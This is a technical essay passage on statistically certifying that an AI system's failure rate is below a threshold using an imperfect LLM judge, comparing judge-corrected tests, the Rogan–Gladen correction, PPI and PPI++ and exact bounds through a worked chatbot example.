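A judge can agree with every human label in the calibration set and still miss many failures in other outputs. Arawjo warns that 100% agreement on 30 items "raises more questions than it answers". The chatbot's calibration set has 200 outputs but only ten failures, and a judge that detects 74% of failures would catch all ten about 5% of the time. If it did, and raised no false alarms, its labels would match the human ones on all 200 outputs, but the effective threshold would still be 13.5%.

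## Two ways to correct a test for judge errors

A tester can use the 200 outputs in the calibration set to correct for the judge's mistakes with either the judge-corrected test or prediction-powered inference (PPI). The chatbot passes both tests. Both are designed to keep the probability of false certification to at most 5%, but with so few known failures that limit is only approximate.

### Moving the cut-off

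In the judge-corrected test of Feng and colleagues, the tester first estimates s and f from the calibration set. The judge flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 4 of the 190 passes, so the estimate of s is 90% and the estimate of f is roughly 2%.

The tester then works out the flag rate of a system exactly on the threshold, by putting τ in place of r in the flag-rate formula:

τ′ = f + (s − f)τ = 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 0.108

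A system fails less than 10% of the time if and only if the judge flags less than 10.8% of its outputs. The tester can therefore test the flag rate, which has 100,000 labels, instead of the failure rate, which has 200.

If the tester knew s and f exactly, the only uncertainty would be sampling error in the flag rate, and the cut-off would be 10.6%. But s and f are estimates, so Feng and colleagues subtract a margin with three variance terms:

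margin = z√(τ′(1 − τ′)/N + τ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − τ)²f(1 − f)/n₀)

Here N is the number of judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and passes in the calibration set. In the running example the three terms are very unequal:

| Source of uncertainty | Outputs behind it | Standard error (percentage points) | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 100,000 | 0.10 | under 1% |
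| Detection rate | 10 failures | 0.95 | 52% |
| False-alarm rate | 190 passes | 0.91 | 48% |

The combined standard error is 1.32 percentage points, which gives a cut-off of

0.108 − 1.645 × 0.0132 = 0.086

The judge flags 6.4% of the chatbot's outputs, which is below the cut-off, so the chatbot is certified. Ten times as many judge labels would barely move the cut-off, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Changing a single label in that set would move it far more. The cut-off would be 10.3% if the judge had caught all ten failures in the set, and 7.2% if it had caught eight.

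Feng and colleagues also tried limiting the estimates of s and f to ranges the tester already believes they fall in. In their experiments this raised power, especially when the calibration set had fewer than 50 outputs. They warn that a wrong range can invalidate the test. If the tester assumes that s is at least 90% when it is really 70%, the converted threshold stays at 10.8% when it should be 8.8%. A system that fails 12.9% of the time then appears to be exactly at the 10% threshold.

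### The prevalence correction of 1978

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction, which solves the flag-rate formula for r:

r = (q − f)/(s − f) = (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.05

Lee and colleagues apply this correction to AI judges. The judge-corrected test does the same calculation on the scale of the flag rate, where its cut-off of 8.6% corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 7.5%. The chatbot's corrected failure rate is 5%.

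The margins differ slightly because Feng and colleagues calculate the variance as if the system's failure rate were at the threshold, while Lee and colleagues use the estimated failure rate. They also add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the judge's record on failures, and do the same for passes. A judge that catches ten out of ten failures is then counted as catching 11 out of 12, so its estimated detection rate still has some variance.

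The correction's main weakness is that it divides by s − f. If a judge flags 60% of failures and 40% of good outputs, s − f is 0.2, and any error in the measured flag rate becomes five times as large in the estimated failure rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance grows as 1/(s − f)². Fiedler also cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner, which found that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. This happens when the correction adds more variance than the squared bias it removes.

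It also leaves some evidence unused. The tester uses the human labels only to measure the judge, not to estimate the failure rate from the 10 failures people found in 200 outputs.

### Starting from the human estimate

PPI does use that fact. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) takes the judge's flag rate on the large dataset and subtracts the judge's error measured on the small one. On the small calibration set, the judge flags 13 of 200 outputs, or 6.5%, while people found 5% to be failures, so the judge overstates the failure rate there by 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's 6.4% flag rate on the large dataset gives an estimated failure rate of 4.9%.

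The same sum in a different order shows why it works:

estimate = human failure rate + λ × (flag rate on the large set − flag rate on the small set)

= 0.05 + 1 × (0.064 − 0.065) = 0.049

The judge flagged slightly more outputs in the calibration set than in the large set. That suggests the calibration set happened to contain slightly more failures than usual, so the tester adjusts the human estimate downwards. The weight λ (lambda) sets the size of the adjustment. The original method uses a weight of 1, and a weight of 0 would ignore the judge.

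A bad judge doesn't bias this estimate. Both flag rates come from the same judge and the same distribution of outputs, so they are equal on average, whatever s and f are. Their difference, and any fixed multiple of it, therefore averages zero. The tester doesn't need to estimate s or f, but does need human labels for outputs from the system under test. The Rogan–Gladen correction could in principle use estimates of s and f from another system, though Fiedler stresses that this works only if the judge errs equally often on both systems.

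A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose the judge flags outputs by tossing a coin. With a weight of 1, the standard error rises from 1.5 percentage points with human labels alone to 3.9, because the judge's flags add only noise.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by choosing λ from the data to make the variance as small as possible. For pass/fail labels, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the best weight as

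λ = N/(N + n) × r(1 − r)(s − f)/(q(1 − q))

where n is the number of human labels. For a coin-tossing judge, s equals f and the weight is zero. In the running example it is 0.70, and the number has a simple meaning. About 70% of the outputs that the judge flags are real failures, compared with 0.5% of those it passes, so one extra flag in the calibration set is worth about 0.7 of an extra failure.

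| Method | Weight λ | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 1.54 |
| PPI | 1 | 1.09 |
| PPI++ | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Feng and colleagues turn the estimate into a certification test by requiring it to be more than 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. For PPI++ the cut-off is 8.4%, well above the chatbot's estimate of 4.9%. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no standard estimator based on the same pass/fail labels has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best weight.

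### How close to 5% is the false certification rate?

Feng and colleagues describe their control of type-I error as a finite-sample guarantee, which would normally mean that it holds at any sample size. Their theorem is weaker than that. It says that the probability of false certification is at most

α + C(1/√N + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀)

for some constant C that they don't calculate. The extra terms vanish as the counts grow, but ten known failures is a small count. If C were 1, the bound in the running example would be 44%. The theorem shows that the test approaches its 5% target with enough data, without saying how far off it is with 200 human labels. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small, and give fewer than five labels as an example.

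For a given judge, the false certification rate can be calculated exactly. Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly at the 10% threshold and the tester has an unlimited supply of judge labels. A calibration set of 200 outputs from this system would contain about 20 failures. The tester's set could contain only ten, either by bad luck or because the outputs came from an earlier and better version of the system.

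| Judge | False certification with 20 failures, 180 passes | False certification with 10 failures, 190 passes |
|---|---|---|
| s = 90%, f = 2% | 3% | 7% |
| s = 90%, f = 0% | 12% | 35% |

The judge in the running example gives a false certification rate near the target. The judge that never raises a false alarm seems better but leads to far more false certificates. It has a 12% chance of catching all 20 failures in the calibration set. When it does, the tester estimates s at 100% with no variance, so the margin almost disappears and the cut-off rises to nearly 10%. A system on the threshold has a true flag rate of 9%, so it passes.

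In general, overestimating a high detection rate makes its estimated variance too small, which shrinks the margin just when the tester needs it. Overestimating a low false-alarm rate has the opposite effect and widens the margin. That is why the first judge in the table does better.

The PPI tests are approximate too. The usual proofs that they keep false certification below α, including the one for PPI++, hold only as the samples grow without limit, although Feng and colleagues call the result "trivial to show". If the judge is useless, PPI++ uses only the human labels and a normal approximation, with a standard error calculated from the observed failure rate. With 200 labels, this rule certifies a system with up to 14 failures, whereas the exact human-only test allows 12. With the limit at 14, a system whose true failure rate is exactly at the threshold has a 9% chance of being certified.

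### The guarantee is an average over calibration sets

Even a test with a false certification rate of exactly 5% might not protect a tester who has one particular calibration set. Feng and colleagues' proof fixes the number of failures in the set but treats the number that the judge catches as a random binomial count, so their guarantee averages over how well the judge happened to do on those failures. They state the theorem as "conditioned on" the calibration data, which sounds as if it applies to the 200 outputs that the tester actually has, but an appendix more accurately describes the guarantee as holding "in expectation" over both datasets.

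The distinction matters because judge labels are plentiful. With an unlimited supply, the flag rate has no sampling error, so the verdict depends only on the calibration set. A system on the threshold has a flag rate of 10.8%. The tester always certifies it if the calibration set puts the cut-off above that rate, and never does if the cut-off is below. The probability of false certification is therefore either 0 or 1 for any one calibration set, and the 5% is the share of sets for which it is 1.

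Suppose the judge flags all 20 failures in the calibration set and 7 of the 180 passes, when its true flag rates are 90% for failures and 2% for passes. The cut-off becomes 11.4%. A tester who had the judge label 100,000 new outputs would almost certainly certify the system again, and could take the second result as confirmation of the first, although only new human labels could expose the error.

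Feng and colleagues give a real case of this kind, in which a small language model classified tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. The model was wrong 41% of the time and the threshold was 30%, so it should have failed. The calibration set had 25 tweets, of which the model had misclassified 8. The judge flagged all 8, but also 9 of the 17 correct ones, which gave an estimated false-alarm rate of 53% and a converted threshold of 67%. On the large dataset the judge flagged 44.7% of the outputs, so the tester certified the model.

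The large dataset shows that those 17 tweets were misleading. If the judge does catch every failure, a flag rate of 44.7% and a failure rate of 41% imply a false-alarm rate of only about 6%. The converted threshold should then have been about 34%, and the model would have failed the test.

Human-only tests also depend on which items happen to be sampled. In another of the paper's examples, with the same model and threshold, the model misclassified only 3 of the 25 labelled tweets. The human-only test certified the model, while the judge-corrected test refused it. The judge-corrected test differs in that one unlucky calibration set can mislead the tester repeatedly, including about other systems if the tester reuses it.

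### Exact bounds and a split error budget

Medical statisticians worked on the small-sample problem in 2020, after an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. The survey found 50 positive results among about 3,300 volunteers, a rate of 1.5%. The test's false-alarm rate had been measured on only a few hundred blood samples, so false alarms could have explained much of that 1.5%.

In *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021), DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues simulated surveys of this size. The usual 95% interval, based on the same three variance terms, contained the true infection rate 90.4% of the time, and bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the data, contained it 89.5% of the time. Coverage fell sharply with fewer samples for measuring false alarms.

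One remedy they examined calculates an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for each of the three rates and then takes the worst case. It divides the permitted error among the three intervals so that all of them are correct at once at least 95% of the time. The resulting interval for the infection rate contained the true rate in nearly every simulation, but it was about 45% longer than the usual one. Feng and colleagues mention Clopper–Pearson bounds as a possible improvement to their own test.

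For certification, the tester needs lower bounds on s and f and an upper bound on q. Suppose the tester allows a 2.4% chance of error for s, 2.4% for f and 0.2% for q, which add up to 5%:

- Having caught 9 failures of 10, the judge has a detection rate of at least 55%.
- Having flagged 4 passes of 190, it has a false-alarm rate of at least 0.57%.
- Having flagged 6,400 outputs of 100,000, it has a flag rate of at most 6.6%.

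The lowest converted threshold consistent with these bounds is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.0057, or 6.0%. The flag rate might be as high as 6.6%, which is above that threshold, so the tester refuses the certificate. No other division of the 5% would change the result. The chatbot passed the approximate test easily, but ten known failures are too few to certify it with this exact test.

The exact test does solve the problem of the judge with no false alarms. When the judge catches 20 failures out of 20, the tester can now conclude only that s is at least 83%, so the converted threshold could be as low as 8.3%. If a system's true failure rate is exactly at the original threshold, the judge flags 9% of its outputs. That is above 8.3%, so the tester refuses to certify it.

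PPI also has an exact version. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove that splitting the error budget between the judge's average and its measured error gives a valid interval at any sample size. For the chatbot, we divide the 5% as before. The judge missed one failure in 200 outputs, so missed failures make up at most 2.8% of all outputs. It raised 4 false alarms, so false alarms make up at least 0.5%. The failure rate is therefore at most 6.6% − 0.5% + 2.8%, or 8.9%, and the chatbot passes. But the exact upper limit from the human labels alone is 8.3%, so here the exact guarantee loses more precision than the judge adds.

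Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, designed a method that doesn't simply combine three separate worst cases. Adapted to certification, it has four steps:

1. Calculate a 99.9% interval for each of s, f and q.
2. List the combinations within those intervals that would put the failure rate exactly on the threshold.
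3. For each combination, simulate how often the data would look at least as favourable as the real data.
4. Certify only if this happens less than 4.7% of the time for every combination.

The remaining 0.3% covers the chance that one of the three intervals is wrong. The simulations can be slow. Cai and colleagues offer a faster version that fixes the sensitivity at its estimate, but it does not keep the exact guarantee. When they reanalysed the survey's original data, the exact interval for the infection rate included zero, so every positive result could have been a false alarm. A standard approximate interval had run from 0.2% to 3.5%.

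Exact bounds can still be wrong when the calibration set is unlucky, but the tester chooses how often that may happen. With the division above, the bounds on s and f are both correct for at least 95.2% of calibration sets. For each of those sets, the probability of false certification is at most 0.2%, however many times the tester repeats the judge's part of the test. The tester can lower the limit on unlucky sets from 4.8% to 1%, but will then need more human labels to keep the same power.

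### Choosing the judge on separate data

All these guarantees assume that the tester chose the judge before looking at the calibration set. In practice, testers often try several judge models or prompts and keep the one that agrees best with the human labels. Its measured error rates are then too low, because the tester selected it partly for how well it happened to do on those outputs.

A judge prompt with a detection rate of 90% and no false alarms has a 12% chance of catching all 20 failures in the calibration set, which is enough for the approximate test to certify a system on the threshold. If a tester tries five such prompts and picks the best performer, the chance that it caught all 20 is 48%, assuming the prompts make their mistakes independently. Prompts for the same model probably share many of their mistakes, so the real figure would be between 12% and 48%.

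Feng and colleagues therefore tell testers to choose the judge on a separate validation set or, if that is impossible, to apply a correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides α by the number of judges tried. Five candidates would then each face a 1% significance level. A separate set is cleaner but uses up scarce failures. If the tester uses half of the chatbot's 200 human labels to choose a judge, about five failures remain for measuring that judge's detection rate. Even if the judge caught all five, its detection rate could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

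## How good a judge must be to add power

The chatbot passes both corrected tests, but that doesn't show that the judge was worth using. By the normal formula, the human-only test already certifies the chatbot 84% of the time. Adding a good judge raises that figure, but adding a mediocre one can lower it.

### The power of the judge-corrected test

Feng and colleagues derive the power of their test for any judge and any system. In the notation used here, it is approximately

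power = Φ((τ′ − q − zσ₀) / σ₁)

where τ′ is the flag rate of a system exactly on the threshold and q is the flag rate of the system under test. The tester uses the combined standard error, σ₀, to set the margin. Putting q in place of τ′ in the same expression gives σ₁, and with 100,000 judge labels the two are almost equal.

τ′ − q equals (s − f)(τ − r), so the judge's mistakes shrink the gap between the chatbot and the threshold from 5 percentage points to 0.88 × 5 = 4.4. But the standard error is only 1.32 points, so the term in brackets is (0.044 − 1.645 × 0.0132)/0.0132 = 1.69 and the power is about 95%.

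| Threshold τ | Significance level α | False-alarm rate f | Power, human-only test | Power, judge-corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 84% | 95% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 52% | 84% |
| 8% | 5% | 2% | 46% | 71% |
| 8% | 1% | 2% | 17% | 44% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 84% | 80% |
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 52% | 56% |

The judge with a 2% false-alarm rate helps most where the human-only test is weak. But raising that rate to 5% is enough to eliminate the gain at α = 5%. A judge with the higher rate would flag nine or ten of the 190 passes in the calibration set, give or take three, and the tester has to widen the margin to allow for that spread.

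These figures come from a normal approximation, which slightly overstates the power of the human-only test. For a calibration set with 10 failures and 190 passes, summing over the probabilities of every possible judge record gives a power of about 93% when f is 2% and 81% when f is 5%. The exact human-only test has a power of 80%, so the judge with more false alarms doesn't reduce power but adds almost none.

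More judge labels would not help much. When f is 2%, the formula gives a power of 87% with 1,000 judge labels, just under 95% with 10,000, and 95.5% with an unlimited supply.

### The break-even condition

Feng and colleagues also work out how good a judge must be for their test to beat the human-only test. They assume unlimited judge labels and a calibration set large enough to contain close to rn failures and (1 − r)n passes. Their test then has more power if and only if

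(s − f)² > [τ²s(1 − s)/r + (1 − τ)²f(1 − f)/(1 − r)] / (r(1 − r))

The derivation compares the terms inside Φ for the two tests. The judge-corrected test has the term (s − f)(τ − r)/√(V/n) − z, where V is the expression in square brackets. For the human-only test, Feng and colleagues write (τ − r)/√(r(1 − r)/n) − z. The z, τ − r and n cancel, and squaring what remains gives the condition.

For the running example, the left side is 0.774 and the right side is 0.731, so the judge barely qualifies. Raising f from 2% to 2.2% would make the two sides equal. Such a narrow margin is hard to reconcile with a rise in power from 84% to 95%.

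The discrepancy comes from the human-only term. Feng and colleagues define the human-only test's margin using the variance of a system exactly at the threshold, τ(1 − τ)/n, but their derivation uses r(1 − r)/n. For the chatbot, this makes the margin more than a quarter too small and puts the test's power too high, at 94.5%. With the right variance, the test that uses the judge has the same power as the human-only test when the judge's false-alarm rate is 4.3%.

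The corrected break-even point also depends on α and the number of human labels, because the z terms no longer cancel. At α = 1% it rises to about 5.6%, which is why the judge with f = 5% helps in the last row of the table. The published condition is still correct in the limit of large n, because the distance from the threshold, in standard errors, grows with n while the margin does not. But when n is that large, both tests certify the chatbot almost every time, so the choice between them hardly matters.

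Feng and colleagues call certification with a higher threshold τ "stricter" because it requires a better judge, even though it lets more systems pass. The test has to predict the flag rate of a system at the threshold, and an error in s matters more when such a system has more failures. A higher τ usually does require a better judge, but if the judge catches every failure, the term for missed failures is zero, and raising τ makes it easier for the judge to qualify.

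They also find that a safer system needs a better judge, because the system produces fewer failures for measuring s. A system that fails 2% of the time produces only about four failures in 200 outputs.

### Results on simulated and real data

Feng and colleagues first compared the tests on simulated labels. They set a 25% threshold, drew 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and repeated each setting 1,000 times for failure rates from 1% to 50%. The judge-corrected test beat the human-only test only when the judge caught most failures and raised few false alarms.

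In one series they held s at 95% and raised f from 5% to 75%. The judge-corrected test clearly outperformed the human-only test when f was 5%, but did no better when f was 50%. The power formula suggests that the advantage disappears before f reaches 50%. For a system that fails 15% of the time, the human-only test has 79% power, while the judge-corrected test has 99% when f is 5% and only 57% when f is 25%.

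The real-data experiments tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, on detecting toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset and hate speech in a collection of tweets. A label counted as a failure if it disagreed with the human one. The experiments also used SafeRLHF, a dataset of replies from Alpaca-7B that people had marked safe or unsafe. The judges were four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.3-70B.

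The results resembled those of the simulations. All the tests kept false certification at about 5%. With the better judges, the judge-corrected test had considerably more power than the human-only test, and it did better with the weaker classifiers. Tests based on PPI usually had even more power, especially when the judge was poor. In the simulations, however, some versions of PPI had no more power than the judge-corrected test when s was high and f was low.

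These conditions favour a judge because the systems fail often. The Qwen model was wrong on 41% of the tweets, so even a small calibration set contained plenty of failures. The experiments are much weaker evidence about a chatbot that fails 5% of the time.

Two more worked examples with 25 human labels use the Qwen model, the same judge and a threshold of 60%, so the correct verdict is to certify. In one, people found 12 failures, and the judge caught all 12 and wrongly flagged 1 of the other 13 outputs. Only the judge-corrected test certified the model. In the other, people found 6 failures, and the judge caught 5 of them and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 19 outputs. This time only the human-only test certified the model.

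On the Jigsaw data, Feng and colleagues also combined two judge prompts and counted a flag only when both agreed. They report a lower false-alarm rate and a higher detection rate than with single prompts. Requiring both votes should reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch a failure that either prompt misses, so the higher detection rate must come from some other difference between the set-ups.

### The same judge is worth more to PPI++

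Unlike the judge-corrected test, PPI++ starts from the failure rate people found, so it can still benefit from a judge that is too poor for that test.

Its value to PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between judge labels and human labels when a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. For pass/fail labels,

ρ² = (s − f)² × r(1 − r) / (q(1 − q))

With unlimited judge labels, PPI++ reduces the variance of the human estimate by the fraction ρ², which is equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²).

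For the judge in the running example, ρ² is 0.61 and the multiplier is 2.6, so 200 human labels combined with the judge are equivalent to about 520 human labels alone. A human-only test with 520 labels would certify the chatbot 99.8% of the time. If f is 5%, ρ² falls to 0.41 and the multiplier to 1.7. This is still equivalent to adding about 140 human labels and gives a power of about 97%, although the judge-corrected test gains nothing from the same judge.

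The table compares the standard errors of the estimates, with 200 human labels, 100,000 judge labels and s = 90%. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at which the judge stops helping.

| Method | Standard error when f = 2% (percentage points) | Standard error when f = 5% (percentage points) | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.54 | 1.54 | – |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.22 | 1.86 | 3.4% |
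| PPI | 1.09 | 1.59 | 4.6% |
| PPI++ | 0.96 | 1.19 | 90% |

PPI++ stops gaining only when f reaches s, where the judge's flags carry no information. Chen and colleagues prove that the order in the table, with PPI++ the most precise and Rogan–Gladen the least, holds in large samples for every imperfect judge that is better than chance. They are more cautious in the summary of their ICML paper, where they call the PPI kind of approach "often, though not always" more reliable than the other.

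The differences are largest for weak judges. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI did. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on both failures and passes, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

The multiplier also depends on how often the system under test fails. With s at 90% and f at 2%, it is 4.5 for a system that fails half the time, 2.6 for one that fails 5% of the time and 1.4 for one that fails 1% of the time. As failures become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the judge's flags, so each flag is weaker evidence of a failure.

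### Do the gains survive in small samples?

The multiplier comes from large-sample theory, in which the tester knows the best weight for the judge. With few human labels, the estimated weight is noisy, and PPI++ can do worse than the theory predicts. Arawjo modified PPI++ to allow for this and built corrected versions of nine standard significance tests.

For each test, Arawjo then simulated 2,046 scenarios in which the groups did not really differ, combining several kinds of judge bias and noise. The corrected tests kept their false positive rates close to 5%. This is good evidence that PPI can correct for a badly biased judge, but it applies only partly to certification. The tests compare groups rather than a single system with a threshold, and Arawjo validated only two of the nine for pass/fail labels. The tests also require the tester to choose the outputs for human labelling at random.

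Arawjo also measured the label gain by working out how many human labels a test without a judge would need to reach the same power. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 judge-labelled items.

| ρ² | Gain predicted with unlimited judge labels | Gain in Arawjo's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | as low as 1.06 times |
| 0.4 | 1.67 times | 1.57 times on average, at least 1.36 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | about 2.3 times |

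Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. For pass/fail labels, those thresholds correspond to κ values of about 0.6 and 0.43. The judge with a 5% false-alarm rate only just reaches the higher threshold.

Arawjo also advises collecting at least 30 human labels per group, with 15 as an absolute minimum. A certification test for rare failures needs far more, because 30 outputs from the chatbot would contain one or two failures, too few to estimate the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones.

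### What it would be worth to know the judge's error rates

Feng and colleagues compare every test with an "oracle", an imaginary tester who knows s and f exactly. With 100,000 judge labels, the oracle's standard error is only about 0.1 percentage points, so it would certify the chatbot practically every time. If a system failed 9.5% of the time, the oracle would certify it in 99.8% of tests, but the real judge-corrected test would do so in only about 10%.

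They prove that, with plenty of judge labels, the oracle always has more power than the real judge-corrected test. In their experiments, the PPI tests did not beat the oracle either. They suggest that combining PPI with a model of the judge's errors might close some of the gap, but the efficiency result of Chen and colleagues for PPI++ leaves little room for that in large samples. The oracle is better because it has information that the labels don't contain.

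*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for calculating this advantage. If the tester knows s and f, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1 + ρ²N/n, where N is the number of judge labels and n the number of human labels. In the running example, the multiplier is about 308, which would make 200 human labels equivalent to more than 60,000. If the tester has to estimate s and f, the multiplier is 2.6.

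As the number of judge labels N increases, the oracle's multiplier grows without limit, but the ordinary tester's can never exceed 1/(1 − ρ²). A tester who has to estimate s and f therefore needs more human labels or a better judge to gain much more power.

### Where current judges fall

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. With a large calibration set, their condition is

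(s − f)² × r(1 − r) ≥ r × s(1 − s) + (1 − r) × f(1 − f)

This is Feng and colleagues' condition with r in place of τ, because an estimate involves no threshold. To satisfy it, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and good outputs must be right at least 85.4% of the time, whatever the system's failure rate. If the system fails 5% of the time, the judge must be right 95.8% of the time.

Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better reply. None of the seven met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge. Users' preferences between two replies are partly a matter of taste, so a judge may do much better when it looks for clear-cut failures.

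Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes. They took 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and treated a tenth of the votes as the human-labelled set. Their 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the 90% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |
| PPI | 35 to 44 |
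| Rogan–Gladen correction | 76 to 96 |

PPI++ is clearly the best of the three, but the comparison doesn't include an interval based on human votes alone. With 41 to 49 votes and a win rate near one half, the normal formula gives such an interval a width of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing. That fits their error rates, which imply a ρ² between about 0.02 and 0.22.

### When the judge is no better than the system it tests

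In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The multiplier for such a judge is therefore at most two, equivalent to doubling the human labels.

For pass/fail labels the limit follows from the formula for ρ². Suppose the judge mislabels at least as many outputs as the system gets wrong:

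r(1 − s) + (1 − r)f ≥ r

Subtracting r(1 − s) from both sides gives (1 − r)f ≥ rs, so the judge's false alarms are at least as common as the failures it catches. At most half of the outputs it flags are therefore real failures. We can write ρ² as the product of two differences. The first is s − f, which is at most 1. The second is the share of real failures among flagged outputs minus the share among passed outputs, which here is at most one half. So ρ² is at most one half, and 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

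The chatbot figures are consistent with this limit. In the running example, the judge mislabels 2.4% of outputs and the chatbot fails on 5%, so the judge is more accurate than the chatbot and the limit does not apply to its multiplier of 2.6. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the judge would mislabel 5.25% of outputs, more than the chatbot's failure rate. The limit would then apply, and the multiplier would be 1.7, which is below it.

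When failures are rare, an apparently excellent judge can be less accurate than the system. If the chatbot failed only 1% of the time, the judge with s = 90% and f = 2% would mislabel about 2.1% of its outputs.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt focused mainly on new models that may be better than any available judge, and found smaller savings in practice than their limit allows. The limit doesn't rule out larger savings where checking an answer is easier than producing one, since a judge can then be more accurate than the system it tests. The limit also applies only when the tester has to learn the judge's error rates from the human labels, so it doesn't apply to the oracle.

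### Accepting some bias to reduce error

Shen and colleagues try to get more from a small calibration set by limiting the values s and f can take. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values of r, s and f that make all the human and judge labels most probable, and in large samples it is as precise as PPI++. The constrained version does the same but keeps s and f within 75% credible intervals calculated from the calibration set.

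On the Jigsaw and SafeRLHF data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates s and f separately in each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a method can reduce it by accepting a little bias to lower the variance. This can improve an estimate, but it is risky for a certificate, because underestimating the failure rate makes false certification more likely. Suppose a method cuts the variance by 28% but underestimates the failure rate by half of its new standard error. Its mean squared error falls by 10%, but a test designed to have a 5% chance of certifying a system whose true failure rate is at the threshold would now have about a 13% chance.

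The risk of false certification is greatest when the tester fixes s and f at single values and gets them wrong. Shen and colleagues prove that the resulting bias does not shrink as the datasets grow, and that errors in f matter most when failures are rare. If the tester fixes f at 3% when it is 2%, a system that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 9.0% of the time. With 100,000 judge labels, the standard error is only about 0.1 percentage points, so the test would certify that system almost every time.

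Ranges estimated from the data are safer than fixed values, but the proofs do not cover them, and the tester uses the same human labels both to set the ranges and to make the estimate. A certificate based on this method would have no proven limit on false certification. The best substitute would be to simulate systems exactly on the threshold, with widely varying values of s and f, and to make the cut-off strict enough for the worst of them.

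## Certifying very low failure rates

The chatbot in the running example fails on one output in twenty, often enough for a good judge to help. For more serious failures, a developer might want a threshold of one in a thousand. At that level, even a judge that looks excellent adds almost nothing to the tests described so far. The judge becomes useful if people check every output it flags.

### Why the false-alarm rate has to shrink too

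Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of its outputs, and the judge has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 outputs there are 100 failures. The judge flags 90 of them, along with 999 good outputs, so only about 8% of its flags are real failures.

The squared correlation between judge and human labels, ρ², is then about 0.07. At that value, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of human labels by only 1.08, so 200 labels become equivalent to 216. When failures are rare, ρ² is close to the detection rate times the share of flags that are real failures. To keep that share constant, f has to fall in proportion to r.

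| Failure rate r | Real failures among flags, f = 1% | PPI++ multiplier, f = 1% | Highest f at which PPI++ doubles the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 3.7 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 48% | 1.7 | 0.71% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 1.08 | 0.072% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 1.01 | 0.0072% |

The table assumes that s is 90%. In the last row, the judge can wrongly flag only about seven good outputs in 100,000.

A different statistical method won't fix this. No standard method beats PPI++ in large samples, and the judge-corrected test of Feng and colleagues does much worse. With a threshold of 0.1%, a tester using that test has to distinguish a flag rate of 1.089% from the 1% that a perfect system would produce. To certify the perfect system 80% of the time, the tester would need about 77,000 human-labelled good outputs just to measure f precisely enough, while the human-only test could certify that system with 2,995 labels.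 A calibration set of 200 outputs from a system at the threshold would also contain no failures 82% of the time, so the tester couldn't estimate s.

### Checking every flag

False alarms cause this problem because the tester doesn't know which flags are false. If people read every flagged output, they can discard the false alarms. Confirmed failures then occur at a rate of s × r, and a high false-alarm rate only means more outputs to read.

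Suppose the judge labels 100,000 outputs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. People check the roughly 1,000 outputs it flags and find no real failures. By the rule of three, the judge's sensitivity s times the true failure rate r is at most 0.003% at 95% confidence. If s is at least 90%, r is at most about 0.0033%.

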